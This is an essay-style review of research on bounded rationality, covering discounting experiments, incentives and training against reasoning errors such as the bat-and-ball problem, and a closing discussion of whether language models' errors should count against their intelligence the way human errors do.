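She discounts the future exponentially, but her answers make her look very impatient over a month and very patient over seven years. A psychologist who saw only her answers could not tell whether this pattern came from her preferences or from imprecise thinking.

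### Discounting without delay

Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2025), in *Complexity and Time*, separated the two explanations by removing the delay and keeping the arithmetic. They asked 500 people online to value payments such as "$50 shrunk 12 times". Each shrinking took 4% off the remaining amount, so this payment was worth:

50 × 0.96¹² ≈ $30.64

The researchers called the task a mirror of valuing $50 in 12 months. In each problem, people chose repeatedly between the shrunk payment and a plain sum of money, which fell in steps of $2. Someone who preferred $32 to the shrunk payment, but preferred the shrunk payment to $30, valued it at about $31. The same people also valued payments delayed by one month for each shrinking in the mirror task. About half did the mirror task first, and nobody knew beforehand that there would be a second task. The delayed payments were hypothetical, but the researchers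 paid any winnings from the mirror task immediately.

A person's patience doesn't affect what a shrunk payment is worth, and any wrong answer could cost her money. Yet people made the same kind of choices as with delays, undervaluing payments that had been shrunk a few times and greatly overvaluing those that had been shrunk many times. With real delays, the yearly discount rate implied by people's answers fell by a little under 6 percentage points for each extra year. In the mirror task, it fell by about 5 points for every 12 extra shrinkings.

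When Enke and colleagues fitted the present-bias formula to the mirror answers, they got a β of 0.85. Nobody had to wait for anything in the mirror questions, but economists would normally take that β as strong evidence of present bias. The same calculation gave a δ of 0.96, exactly the rate at which the payments shrank, so the error showed up almost entirely as present bias.

People who put a low value on shrunk payments also tended to put a low value on delayed ones. The correlation was 0.34 after the researchers removed the part that arises because longer delays and more shrinkings both lower the value. Other researchers have found a correlation about as high between the choices people make about delayed money and the choices they make when given the same options several months later.

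Carelessness could explain some of this. A person who clicked near the middle of every list to finish quickly would give similar answers in both tasks. Her answers wouldn't measure her patience or show that she was unable to solve the problem. Anyone who can multiply could work out the value of $50 shrunk 12 times in a few minutes with pencil and paper. Each participant had only a 20% chance of a bonus based on a single choice, so a rough guess may have been resource-rational, meaning that a better answer wouldn't have been worth the effort. The experiment shows that people discount hyperbolically when they don't calculate precisely, but it doesn't show that they are unable to calculate precisely.

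### Doubt, inconsistency and harder sums

If imprecise thinking causes hyperbolic discounting, people who are sure of their answers should show less of it. Enke and colleagues asked another 645 people how certain they were about each valuation of a delayed payment, and had them repeat some of the valuations. People expressed some doubt about 75% of their decisions, and gave a different answer in 60% of the repeats.

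People's implied yearly discount rate was about 4.5 times as high for a delay of one month as for a delay of seven years when they had doubts, but only twice as high when they had none. The decline with delay was even smaller in decisions that people were both sure of and consistent about. It was only a tenth as large as in the other decisions, which made these choices close to exponential discounting. The results were similar among 500 people who chose between real food-delivery vouchers with delays of up to a year.

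Enke and colleagues infer that errors cause at least 90% of the decline in impatience over longer delays. This estimate assumes that confident and doubtful people would have similar preferences if they all thought clearly, which may not be true. However, individuals also tended to discount more hyperbolically on problems where they were less sure than usual, which differences between people can't explain.

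The researchers also made the problems harder for 302 people. Some saw $40 written as "$(4*8/2)+(8*9/2)-12", and others saw the dates written in the same way. All had 25 seconds to answer. Average doubt rose from 22% to 35%, and people discounted more hyperbolically. Because the sums and the time limit were introduced together, it is unclear how much each contributed. But neither should change how much people want money now.

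Another result is hard to explain by preferences of any kind. Suppose a woman values $100 in a year the same as $58 today. She also values it the same as $70 in six months, and values $70 in six months the same as $49 today. She has therefore valued the same payment at both $58 and $49. A steeper or shallower discount function would not remove the contradiction, because the discount for a year must equal the combined discount for its two halves. But she would contradict herself in this way if she treated six months too much like a year. Enke and colleagues found the pattern only in people who doubted their answers, and it was just as strong in the mirror task.

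People who are unsure of a choice also behave as if they might have made a mistake. In the earlier study by Enke and Graeber, unsure people were twice as likely to change their choice when they heard what professional economists advised. Someone who simply wanted the money sooner would have less reason to take advice.

### What the mirror task does not explain

Present bias does not disappear entirely. Researchers can test for it, for example, by asking a person to choose between money today and money in six months, and then between money in six months and money in a year. The payments are six months apart in both choices, so the choices are about equally hard to work out. If she is more impatient in the first choice, the likely reason is that one of its payments is immediate.

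Enke and colleagues included choices like these and found that people's yearly discount rate was about 3 to 4 percentage points higher when the earlier payment was immediate. The difference was unrelated to how unsure people were and did not grow when the problems were harder. It was reversed in the mirror task. The researchers therefore accept that this method measures real present bias, uninflated by complexity. They object to inferring it from the general shape of people's discounting, which gives a much larger figure.

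Even the small effect they found may not reflect how strongly people are tempted in daily life. Money is a poor test of temptation because getting it sooner doesn't mean enjoying it sooner. A person with savings can buy dinner tonight whether she receives $50 today or in June.

### Are more intelligent people more patient?

If limited computation makes people impatient, more intelligent people should be more patient. In *Delay discounting and intelligence*, Shamosh and Gray (2008) combined 26 results from 24 studies and found that more intelligent people are only slightly more patient. The average correlation between intelligence and discounting (preferring smaller, sooner rewards to larger, later ones) was −0.23. If both follow a bell curve, a person of above-average intelligence has about a 57% chance of being more patient than average.

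*Individual Differences in Delay Discounting*, a study of 103 adults, gives limited support to the idea that working memory accounts for the link between intelligence and discounting. The idea is plausible because valuing a delayed reward means keeping several things in mind. In the study, people with better working memory discounted delayed rewards less, but working memory explained nothing beyond what general intelligence explained.

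The correlation also doesn't show that intelligence changes what people want. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022) describes a similar problem in research on gambling. People with lower cognitive ability may make more errors, and in most tests of risk-taking, random choices look like a taste for risk. In a test of patience where most people choose to wait, random choices look like impatience.

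### Mental load

If patience requires computation, occupying people's memory should also make them more impulsive. Hinson, Jameson and Whitney (2003), in *Impulsive Decision Making and Working Memory*, found that it did. In their first experiment, people chose between a smaller sum now ($100 to $1,000) and a larger sum ($1,200 to $2,000) after a delay of one week to two years. How steeply they discounted delayed rewards, measured by k, averaged 0.646 when they had to remember five digits while choosing and 0.301 when they didn't.

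The original researchers then shared their data with a second group. Franco-Watkins, Pashler and Rickard (2006), in *Does working memory load lead to greater impulsivity?*, concluded that the digits had made some people choose more randomly. People took the immediate money in 25% of choices without the digits and in 30% with them. If a fifth of the choices made under load were random, half of those would go to the immediate money, and the overall figure would be:

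0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 50% = 30%

People would then look more impulsive without wanting the money any sooner. If they had initially taken the immediate money 75% of the time, random choices would have made them look more patient.

The individual results fit this explanation. People whose k rose more under load also tended to become more erratic in their choices, with a correlation of 0.88. The three people whose k rose by far the most took the immediate money 51% of the time, about what random choice would produce. Without them, the correlation was still 0.53. Two of the original researchers replied that the correlation disappeared when they left out a fourth person as well, and that a later experiment in their paper showed no such correlation. Franco-Watkins and colleagues answered that the fourth person was not extreme enough to leave out, and that the later experiment had used different choices.

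*Taxing executive processes does not necessarily increase impulsive decision making* (2010) reports a further experiment in which a more demanding second task made 53 people's choices more inconsistent but not more impulsive. Enke and Graeber also cite several studies in which people with fewer mental resources available became less patient over short delays and more patient over long ones. We would expect this pattern if people fell back on a rough guess, but not if mental load weakened their resistance to temptation, which shouldn't make them more patient at any delay.

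These experiments support the idea that valuing delayed rewards uses some of a person's limited capacity for computation. They give much less support to the popular idea that people give in to their desires when their minds are busy.

### Time to think

Giving people more time tests this in the other direction. In *Waiting to Choose*, Imas, Kuhn and Mironova (2022) hired 122 people online to count zeros in tables of digits. Each person could do up to 40 tables in a first hour of work or put off some or all of them until a second hour, which usually meant doing more tables. For instance, in one set of options, someone who put off all 40 had to do 60. The researchers varied when people learned their options and when they chose.

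| Group | Average number of tables in the first work period |
|---|---|
| Learned the options, chose and started work at once | 30.4 |
| Learned the options, waited an hour, then chose and started work | 35.4 |
| Learned the options and chose, then started work an hour later | 31.6 |
| Waited an hour, then learned the options, chose and started work | 29.1 |

Present bias cannot explain why the second group did more work early. When they made their choice, work was just as immediate for them as for the first group, so they should have been just as tempted to put it off. If temptation were the main problem, the third group should have done best, because they chose while all the work was still in the future. Waiting without knowing the options did not help the fourth group, so the benefit seems to come from having time to think about the choice itself.

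Imas and colleagues got a similar result in a laboratory with 72 people, where they could check that nobody asked for advice during the wait. The hour's wait made no difference to how well people did on Frederick's reflection test. The researchers also gave coupons for flour to 258 customers of a grocery shop in Bukavu, in the Democratic Republic of Congo. A coupon was worth one bag on the first day it could be used, and one more bag for each day the customer waited after that, up to five. When customers could use the coupon at once, 25% took the single bag. When they had to wait a day first, 9% did.

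The shop experiment is less conclusive than the others. Customers who could redeem a coupon immediately were already in the shop, whereas those who had to wait needed to come back anyway, so waiting longer for more flour required no extra trip. The online groups were also small, with about 30 people each. Besides giving people time to think, an hour's wait might let their initial reluctance to start a dull job fade. Still, the results fit the view that people put work off partly because they haven't considered how much extra work the delay will create.

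### Does self-control run out?

In the 1990s the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use, an idea they called ego depletion. On their account, people choose more impulsively after exerting self-control, so someone who has spent the afternoon being polite to rude customers is less able to resist cake in the evening.

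The theory has not held up well. Two large multi-laboratory replications, led by Martin Hagger in 2016 and Kathleen Vohs in 2021, found little or no effect. Brewer et al. (2017) ran four experiments and found strong evidence that people's motivation had changed, but minimal evidence that their capacity for control had run down.

Kurzban and his co-authors (2013) propose that the unpleasant feeling of mental effort reflects the value of what else a person could be doing with the same mental processes. Their explanation doesn't require a mental resource that runs out. On this account, a student who has been revising for three hours feels tired because reading the next page is worth less to her than talking to a friend. She is still able to read it, and probably would if someone offered her £100.

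A computational budget in this sense is more like an hour in the day, which a person can use for only one thing at a time. The failure of ego depletion therefore doesn't count against the evidence from the mirror task or the waiting periods, though it weakens the claim that people give in to temptation because they have used up their ability to resist.

### The case for temptation

The best evidence that people really favour the present comes from effort and consumption, which they can't save or borrow like money. In 2015, Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger published an experiment in which people divided tedious tasks between two dates, first in advance and then again when the earlier date arrived. Imas and colleagues report that the experiment gave a β of 0.90, which means people treated a later task as about 90% as unpleasant as the same task now. Because people faced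 the same decision both times, it is hard to explain the change in their choices by the difficulty of the arithmetic.

Imas and colleagues obtained a very similar figure, 0.91, from their own data. They also estimated that having no time to think made people discount later work by a factor of 0.84, on top of present bias. So in this experiment both explanations were partly right, and lack of thought mattered more.

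Present bias can also appear over delays too short to need any calculation. In a 2007 study that Imas and colleagues describe, Samuel McClure and colleagues had people choose between rewards to consume immediately, in 10 minutes or in 20 minutes. People showed present bias when one of the rewards was immediate, but the researchers detected none when they delayed every reward by 10 minutes. Comparing 10 minutes with 20 is no easier than comparing no delay with 10 minutes, so complexity can hardly explain the difference.

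People also take steps to restrain themselves. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin studied a savings account in the Philippines that stopped customers from withdrawing their money until they reached a date or a sum they had chosen. Such an account makes sense for customers who expect to know the right thing to do but not do it. If they expected only to miscalculate, they would do better to get advice and keep access to their money. However, Enke and Graeber cite work by Mariana Carrera and colleagues showing that some apparent demand for restraint is itself a mistake, caused by noise in people's decisions.

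The meta-analysis *Delayed Reward Discounting and Addictive Behavior* (MacKillop et al., 2011) found that people with addictive behaviour discount delayed rewards more steeply than others. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations in studies of clinical samples and 0.45 in other studies. If discounting follows a bell curve, the clinical figure means that about 73% of people with an addiction discount more steeply than the average person without one. But both erratic choices and strong desires can produce a steep discount rate, and the figures don't show which is responsible. They also don't show whether steep discounting leads to addiction or results from it.

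### Which impulsive choices does the budget explain?

Limited computation best explains impulsive choices in which a person has to work out what waiting is worth. Examples include choices about pensions and loans, and Frederick's choice between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month. A person may notice the extra $400 without noticing that few investments pay 12% in a month. If she changed her mind after someone did the calculation for her, her first choice was a mistake about value.

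Some impatient choices aren't mistakes, and neither limited computation nor temptation is needed to explain them. A tenant who will lose her flat unless she pays the rent on Friday is right to take $3,400 now rather than a larger sum later, and so is a man with a month to live.

Limited computation does not explain the impulsive choices of people who already know the value of waiting. An accountant with high-interest credit-card debt can calculate the interest better than most people. If she sincerely planned to pay off the debt but a week later buys a coat instead, temptation is a more likely cause than limited computation.

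Limited computation might also explain why people give in to temptation, if resisting takes mental effort. In *Deciding How To Decide*, Boureau, Sokol-Hessner and Daw (2015) treat many problems of self-control as a competition between an automatic way of deciding and one that uses more mental resources. This works well for a man who eats a whole bag of crisps while watching television, since he would have to pay attention to what he is doing in order to stop. It works less well for a smoker who finds the packet empty at midnight, remembers that she meant to give up, and walks to the petrol station in the rain, because getting a cigarette takes her more thought and effort than going to bed would have.

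## Do the errors go away with more effort, higher stakes or training?

If people make reasoning errors because careful thought takes more effort than a right answer is worth to them, they should make fewer errors when a right answer is worth more. Researchers have tested this by offering people money for right answers. They have also tried warning people that a problem is harder than it looks, and teaching them how to solve it.

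The right remedy depends on the cause of the error, so the three people who misjudged the chance of rolling two sixes need different ones. A prize would help the one who answered without thinking, because she had the mental capacity to work it out but didn't use it. Pencil and paper would help the one who lost her place, because her capacity was too small. Neither would help the one who had never learned to multiply the chances of independent events, because she needs to be taught the method (what Perkins calls mindware).

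### A month's income for a right answer

Most earlier experiments on money and reasoning errors compared no reward with a small one. Enke and colleagues ran their experiment in Nairobi because they could afford to offer students there more than a month's income. The 1,236 students worked on six kinds of task: problems from Frederick's reflection test, the mammography and car accident problems stated in percentages, the same two problems stated in counts, the abstract card task, the card task about the drinking age, and an anchoring task.

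Each student first answered two questions without a bonus, then learned about the bonus and answered two questions of a different kind. The researchers randomly assigned each session a bonus of either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130), which was more than the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings. They then picked one of the two bonus questions at random and paid the student if her answer was right.

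| Task | Seconds per question, small bonus | Seconds per question, large bonus | Right, no bonus | Right, small bonus | Right, large bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection test | 157 | 213 | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Mammography and car accidents, percentages | 303 | 445 | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Mammography and car accidents, counts | 369 | 560 | 25% | 25% | 32% |
| Cards, abstract | 175 | 227 | 12% | 19% | 14% |
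| Cards, drinking age | 106 | 135 | 53% | 59% | 62% |

Across all six tasks, students spent 39% longer per question when offered the large bonus than when offered the small one, so they believed the money was real and tried harder for it. But only their scores on the reflection test improved by more than chance could easily explain. Error rates with the large bonus still ranged from about 40% to 90%.

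In the anchoring task, each student used her phone number and year of birth to produce a number close to 20 or close to 80. She then estimated something unrelated, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Students with the high number gave estimates about 30 points higher than students with the low one, regardless of the bonus.

That result counts against Lieder's theory of anchoring, in which people stop adjusting their estimate when another step isn't worth the time. A large bonus should have led the students to adjust further, as higher penalties for errors did in Lieder's own experiments. Enke and colleagues reject the theory based on their study. But a student who knows nothing about Jupiter has no better estimate to adjust towards, however large the bonus, so the theory might still hold for questions that people know something about.

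The researchers had also asked 68 people, most of them professional experimental economists, to predict the results. The forecasters expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25% and the large bonus to improve it by another 25%, which was too optimistic for every task.

The evidence against an effect of money is stronger for some tasks than for others. On the abstract cards and the problems stated in percentages, the data rule out an improvement of more than 3 or 4 percentage points from the larger bonus. An improvement of up to 14 points is still possible on the drinking-age cards, and up to 18 on the problems stated in counts, so a large reward might help noticeably when a problem is easier to grasp. The comparison with no bonus is less reliable than the comparison between bonuses, because every student did the unpaid questions first.

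### Why money did so little

Some students had not been spending enough thought on the reflection test, since the large bonus raised the share of right answers by 10 points. The cost of thinking can't explain why half of the answers were still wrong. Suppose a student felt 98% sure that the ball cost 10 shillings (the researchers had converted the prices). She had an even chance that the researchers would pay for that question, so if checking would catch any mistake, its value to her was:

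0.02 × 0.5 × 13,000 = 130 shillings

That is about a third of a day's income for a few seconds' work. Students also spent an average of more than three and a half minutes on each of these questions, including reading time, so most had time to check.

The students may not have seen any need to check their answers. On a scale from 0 to 7, they rated their confidence in their reflection-test answers at 6.2 on average, although most were wrong. Their confidence hardly changed with the size of the bonus. A reward makes it more valuable to find a mistake, but it doesn't help people notice that they have made one.

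The problems stated in percentages are a clearer case of people lacking a method. Students who could win the large bonus spent almost seven and a half minutes on each problem, and 8% of their answers were close to correct. Someone who knows Bayes' theorem and has a calculator needs about a minute. The students had enough time, since the session allowed up to 100 minutes and nobody used all of it. Limited working memory may have made the arithmetic harder, which would help explain why people do better with natural frequencies. But even when the problems used counts and included a diagram, about two thirds of the answers were wrong.

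A lack of mental resources explains errors on the card task even less well. Students were several times as likely to solve the drinking-age version as the abstract one, although both have the same number of cards and rules of the same logical form.

Enke and colleagues similarly infer that people need "the right way of looking at the problem" more than effort. Within each bonus level, a student who spent an extra minute on a question was only about one percentage point more likely to get it right. This correlation alone is weak support, because students also tend to take longer on problems they find difficult, which could hide a real benefit of thinking. The random assignment of bonuses avoids this weakness, and its results support the same conclusion for the abstract problems.

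### Telling people that they are wrong

A person who doesn't suspect a mistake might correct it if someone pointed it out. In 59 studies with 72,310 people, Meyer and Frederick (2023, *The formation and revision of intuitions*) tried this and many other ways of getting people to reconsider the bat-and-ball problem.

Some participants saw a yellow exclamation mark beside a warning that many people get the problem wrong because they don't check. According to Upworthy, the warnings improved performance, "but not by much". The researchers then told nearly 8,000 people, in eight tests, that the answer was not 10 cents. This hint raised the share of right answers by 16 to 22 percentage points when people could revise an earlier answer. Byrd reports in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* that nearly half of the online participants kept their answer of 10 cents anyway.

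Meyer and Frederick call people "careless" if they answer 10 cents but correct themselves after the hint, and "hopeless" if they still don't give the right answer. The careless are the best evidence that people had mental capacity they didn't use, because they found the answer without being told how to solve the problem. The "hopeless" label is less useful because it covers people who are "unable or unwilling" to work out the answer, and only inability would count against someone's intelligence.

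Unwillingness seems to be common. In one version of the bat-and-ball problem, where the two cost $110 together, researchers told people that the answer was $5 and asked them to enter the number 5. Marginal Revolution's *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* (2023) reports that 23% still got it wrong. Copying a number requires no reasoning, so probably many of these people weren't reading, weren't cooperating, or suspected a trick. The economist who wrote the post wanted to see the experiment repeated with payment for right answers, though he doubted payment would change much. The Nairobi students did have a reason to cooperate, and half of their answers to such problems were still wrong.

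Another of Meyer and Frederick's experiments shows how a mistake can survive a check. They told some people that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10, and hardly anyone said yes when asked whether the prices differed by $100. They asked other people to work out the prices from the usual problem, and most answered $100 and $10. When those who gave this answer were asked whether their prices differed by $100, three quarters said they did, according to CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*.

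Poor arithmetic is an unlikely explanation. If, say, 60% of those who worked out the prices gave $100 and $10, and three quarters of them defended the answer, then 45% of the whole group failed a subtraction that almost everyone could do when the prices came from someone else. These people also had a method and enough memory to carry it out. They seem to have checked their own answers less honestly than they would have checked a stranger's. Meyer and Frederick found that people defend a wrong answer more often when it is nearly right, and the difference of $90 here is close to the correct $100.

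This experiment doesn't fit neatly under any of the three causes. It helps explain a result that Meyer calls "somewhat disappointing". Time pressure makes people much less likely to solve the bat-and-ball problem, but encouraging them to take longer hardly helps. People need time to correct their first answer, but they may spend any extra time confirming it instead.

### Teaching the method

Boissin, Caparos and colleagues (2021), in *From bias to sound intuiting*, gave people the right answer instead of a hint, with a short explanation, without algebra, of why 10 cents can't be right. In a first trial with 104 people, 21% solved the original problem. After reading the explanation, 68% solved a similar problem about a banana and an apple.

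The researchers then used the two-response method to find out whether the training improved people's first answers or only their second ones. Participants had eight seconds to give the first answer while remembering a pattern of crosses. In the larger of two experiments, 47 people tried three problems and read an explanation after each, while 43 others tried the same problems without explanations. The training took less than five minutes.

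Thirty-four of the trained participants came back two months later, answered new problems and then went through the training again. The table shows how often they were right.

| | Before training | Just after | Two months later | After a second lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 6% | 58% | 40% | 70% |
| Second answer | 12% | 66% | 52% | 75% |

Most of the improvement appeared in the first answers. On second answers, the untrained group improved only from 6% to 12%, so practice alone explains little of the immediate gain. The researchers did not test an untrained group after two months. However, the participants who returned had started with scores close to the trained group's average, so the lasting gain probably doesn't come from better reasoners being more likely to return.

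People may have only learned a trick, such as halving whatever number comes to mind. Boissin and colleagues tested this with a new problem. A bat and two balls cost $2.60, and the bat costs $2 more than the two balls. How much does one ball cost? The tempting answer is 60 cents, and halving it gives 30 cents, but the correct answer is 15 cents. In the trained group, the share of correct second answers to problems like this rose from 15% to 42%, compared with a rise from 6% to 14% in the untrained group. Some trained people did start halving, but they were mainly those who had not learned to solve the ordinary version.

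The lesson did not help with the other problems tested. The trained group improved no more than the untrained group on simple arithmetic or on questions such as what position a runner holds after overtaking the person in second place (second, not first).

Boissin and colleagues argue that the training shows a failure of performance, not of competence. They reason that nobody could learn algebra from scratch in five minutes, so people must already have had the knowledge they needed and failed to use it. This is convincing about the arithmetic, but people who can add and subtract may still not know which sum "$1.00 more than" requires, and the explanation supplied that step.

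Meyer thinks many of the quick right answers that De Neys and his colleagues have found in untrained people come from people who have met several versions of the problem and are applying a solution they worked out earlier. This doesn't weaken the training results. After a short lesson, most people could apply the method in eight seconds with their memory occupied, so it takes little time or memory once someone knows it.

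Comparing the hint with the explanation gives a rough idea of how much each cause contributes to the bat-and-ball error. In Boissin's first trial, 79% of participants were wrong at first, and 47% of all participants switched to the right answer after the explanation. Meyer and Frederick's hint raised the share of right answers by about 20 percentage points. So perhaps a quarter of those who got the problem wrong needed only a reason to think again, about a third needed the explanation, and the rest stayed wrong after both. The two studies used different people and procedures, so these shares could easily be off by 10 points or more.

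### Training that carries over

Boissin and colleagues note that most debiasing training helps with only one kind of puzzle, and name a 2015 study by Carey Morewedge and colleagues as a possible exception. Morewedge's team used games and videos to teach people about several biases, including anchoring and the tendency to look for evidence that confirms what they already think. People made fewer of these errors afterwards, and the benefit lasted at least two months.

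A test that resembles the training may remind people of what they learned. In 2019 Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge avoided this by studying graduate students who solved a business case for their course without knowing it was connected to the training. Students who had already trained were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted their initial hypothesis. The students' timetable decided who trained first, which is weaker than random assignment, and the benefit was shown on only one business case. Still, this is better evidence of useful learning than a higher score on another puzzle.

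### Methods that people can share

Not knowing a method matters for the argument from errors because general intelligence includes the ability to learn. A student who can't solve the mammography problem today, but could after studying a textbook for an afternoon, lacks a piece of knowledge. Nobody had Bayes' theorem until someone worked it out in the eighteenth century. The psychologists who mark the students' answers wrong learned it from other people, and people who could never have discovered it now use it.

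The experiments mostly exclude this side of human thinking. The Nairobi students had to answer alone in a single session, and many had presumably never studied the relevant methods. Outside the laboratory, a sensible person with a month's income at stake would look the method up or ask someone who knew it. The experiment therefore measures how far incentives improve unaided reasoning, and they could improve a person's chance of getting the right answer more if she were free to seek help.

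A critic can reply that shared methods help only people who recognise when to use them. The Stanford doctoral students knew the conjunction rule and still got the Linda problem wrong. Boissin's participants learned to work out the price of a ball but not a runner's place in a race. If people have to learn separately when each method applies, their learning is less general than the range of their textbooks suggests. This is a serious objection to the claim that people easily apply what they learn from one problem to the next. It is a weaker objection to the claim that they can learn to solve almost any problem of this kind, because each lesson is short and many of its effects last.

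People can also arrange things so that nobody has to recognise the problem. In Meyer's example, someone borrows $100 and pays back $10 a month for a year. The effective annual rate is 41.3%, because she returns most of the money long before the year ends, but the loan seems to cost 20% because she repays $120 in total. Meyer predicts that people would still believe the 20% figure after someone explained this to them. Many countries require lenders to state the annual rate on the contract, so borrowers can compare loans correctly without knowing the formula or realising that they need one.

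## Should machines' errors be judged by the same rule?

Critics of AI often cite a machine's mistakes as evidence that it lacks intelligence, just as others have cited people's mistakes against them. The mathematician Alan Turing objected to this argument when hardly any computers existed. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, Turing (1947) told the London Mathematical Society that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent".

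He was answering an argument from logic. For some logical systems, no machine can correctly separate all the formulas that have a proof from those that don't, so a machine built for this job must sometimes fail to answer. According to the argument, a human mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to reach a decision about any formula.

Turing replied that the machine deserves fair play. Its designers could let it give an occasional wrong answer instead of none. For example, it could search possible proofs one by one, and report that a formula has no proof if it finds none in a million steps. It would then always answer, but would be wrong about any formula whose shortest proof comes later in the search. Mathematicians also blunder when they try new techniques. Turing thought people would overlook these blunders and give the mathematician another chance, but would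 probably show the machine no mercy.

The theorem rules out infallibility only on problems that no single method can always solve, so it doesn't excuse getting the price of a ball wrong. Errors aren't a sign of intelligence either, since anyone can make them by tossing a coin. Turing argues that solving new problems involves trying methods that may fail. A rule against failure would therefore rule out this kind of problem-solving in both people and machines.

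Turing also wanted machines to be treated fairly over training. He argued that a mathematician spends years learning from others and adds little to their knowledge, so nobody should expect a machine to work everything out alone. Turing (1950) later argued that a man pretending to be a machine would soon give himself away by his slow and inaccurate arithmetic, but that this would not show he couldn't think.

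### The parity argument

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence*, published in Nature, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued that current large language models are already generally intelligent. Erika Johnson describes their argument in an article for the University of California, where all four work. By general intelligence they mean strong performance across many domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning. They don't require a machine to be perfect, master every task or work as a human brain does, because no person is perfect or can do everything, and the brain is only one possible design.

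Language models sometimes "hallucinate", which means that they present false information as fact. Chen and colleagues reply that people have false memories and cognitive biases. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People make errors, including systematic ones.
2. People are generally intelligent.
3. So making errors does not rule out general intelligence.
4. So a machine's errors do not, by themselves, show that it lacks general intelligence.

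The conclusion follows, but it only removes an objection to machine intelligence. The same argument applies to a pocket calculator that makes errors because of a broken key, so the case for a machine's intelligence has to come from what it can do. Chen and colleagues describe three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the next includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think the leading models have reached the first two, and point out that few people reach the third. At the lowest level, researchers found in 2025 that judges took the model GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be human.

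The argument also depends on its second premise. Someone who believes that people's errors show a lack of general intelligence can accept equal treatment and conclude that neither people nor machines have it. Perhaps for this reason, Chen claims only that models have general intelligence "insofar as individual humans" do.

### Same answers, different processes

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, reply that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among photographs they had never seen. This doesn't show that pigeons can reason flexibly about other things. In a more recent study, people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people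 tended to hold back and the models tended to answer confidently.

In the news study, however, the difference in process also appeared in behaviour, as a difference in confidence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence in support of their position. That definition counts only success in achieving goals, so a difference that never affected what a system did would not matter under it.

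Their point is stronger as a warning about prediction. An employer can infer a lot about a person from a good score on a short test, because people who can do one thing can usually do certain others. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* observes that tests designed for people rely on the test-taker not having memorised large parts of the internet. A language model may have seen the questions, or very similar ones, during training. Its score therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the same score would for a person, until someone tests the model on problems it can't have seen.

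In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus argues that human errors don't excuse those of machines. He says that people make false statements because they lie, misremember or don't think, whereas a language model produces true and false statements by the same process of reconstructing which words are likely, and never checks its facts. He adds that human fallibility doesn't fix a machine's faults, because developers want machines that reason reliably, not copies of people.

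Marcus is right that machines' errors need fixing even when people make the same ones. A patient who receives the wrong dose from a machine is no better off because a tired nurse might have made the same mistake. But whether a machine is reliable enough for a job is a different question from whether it is intelligent, since even a brilliant chemist may be too forgetful to run a pharmacy.

His contrast between causes of error is less convincing. Many human errors also come from a process that usually gives right answers. Judging by resemblance, for example, usually works well but fails on the Linda problem. His claim that models never check their output also applies less well to a model that writes out its working and can revise it than to one that answers immediately.

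### What a pattern of errors can show

Two pupils each get 90 out of 100 multiplications right. The first gets the ten longest wrong, while the second gets ten wrong that were missing from a list she had memorised, including 2 × 14. Their error rates are the same, but the first pupil can multiply within limits and the second may not be able to multiply at all. A mistake is evidence against an ability if someone without the ability would be more likely to make it than someone who has it. The parity argument does not weaken this kind of evidence.

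The Yale Review describes machine abilities as "jagged", because a system can do very well on some problems and fail on others that look similar. Researchers at Apple found that all the models they tested did substantially worse on school arithmetic problems when the problems included irrelevant details. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are rather small. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because small kiwis still count. Someone who assumes that every number must be used would subtract five and answer 185.

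This is evidence that the models relied partly on the usual form of school problems instead of the story. But people also expect the details in a question to matter, which is how Hertwig and Gigerenzer explain some answers to the Linda problem. Researchers would have to give people the same altered problems to find out whether only machines make this mistake.

Jaggedness also depends on which tasks count as easy. A model that proves theorems but miscounts kiwis looks very uneven if easy tasks are the ones people do well. A person who can follow the plot of a film but can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in her head also looks very uneven when judged by what is easy for a computer.

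### How to compare people and machines fairly

In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between competence and performance to machines. He called for "species-fair" comparisons, which avoid mistaking a superficial obstacle for a missing ability. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers use the distinction mainly to question models' successes. Researchers, they say, readily suspect that a model passed a test without having the ability, like a student who cheated, but seldom consider that a model may have failed despite having it, like a student who was too nervous to show what they knew.

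A comparison between people and machines can be unfair simply because the two were prepared differently for the task. Yair Lakretz and colleagues found that people did better than language models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses. But the people had received training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

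The way a question is asked can also hide a model's ability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared two ways of testing whether a model can tell "Every child has studied" from "Every child have studied". One was to ask the model which sentence was better, and the other was to check which sentence it gave the higher probability. The second method often showed a better command of grammar, because the first also requires the model to answer questions about grammar. Many people who speak perfectly would struggle to explain the rule.

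Some excuses are harder to assess. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person on puzzles such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" The answer is MNQ, because the last letter moves two places. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that a shuffled alphabet forces the solver to count positions, which models do badly unless they can run a computer program.

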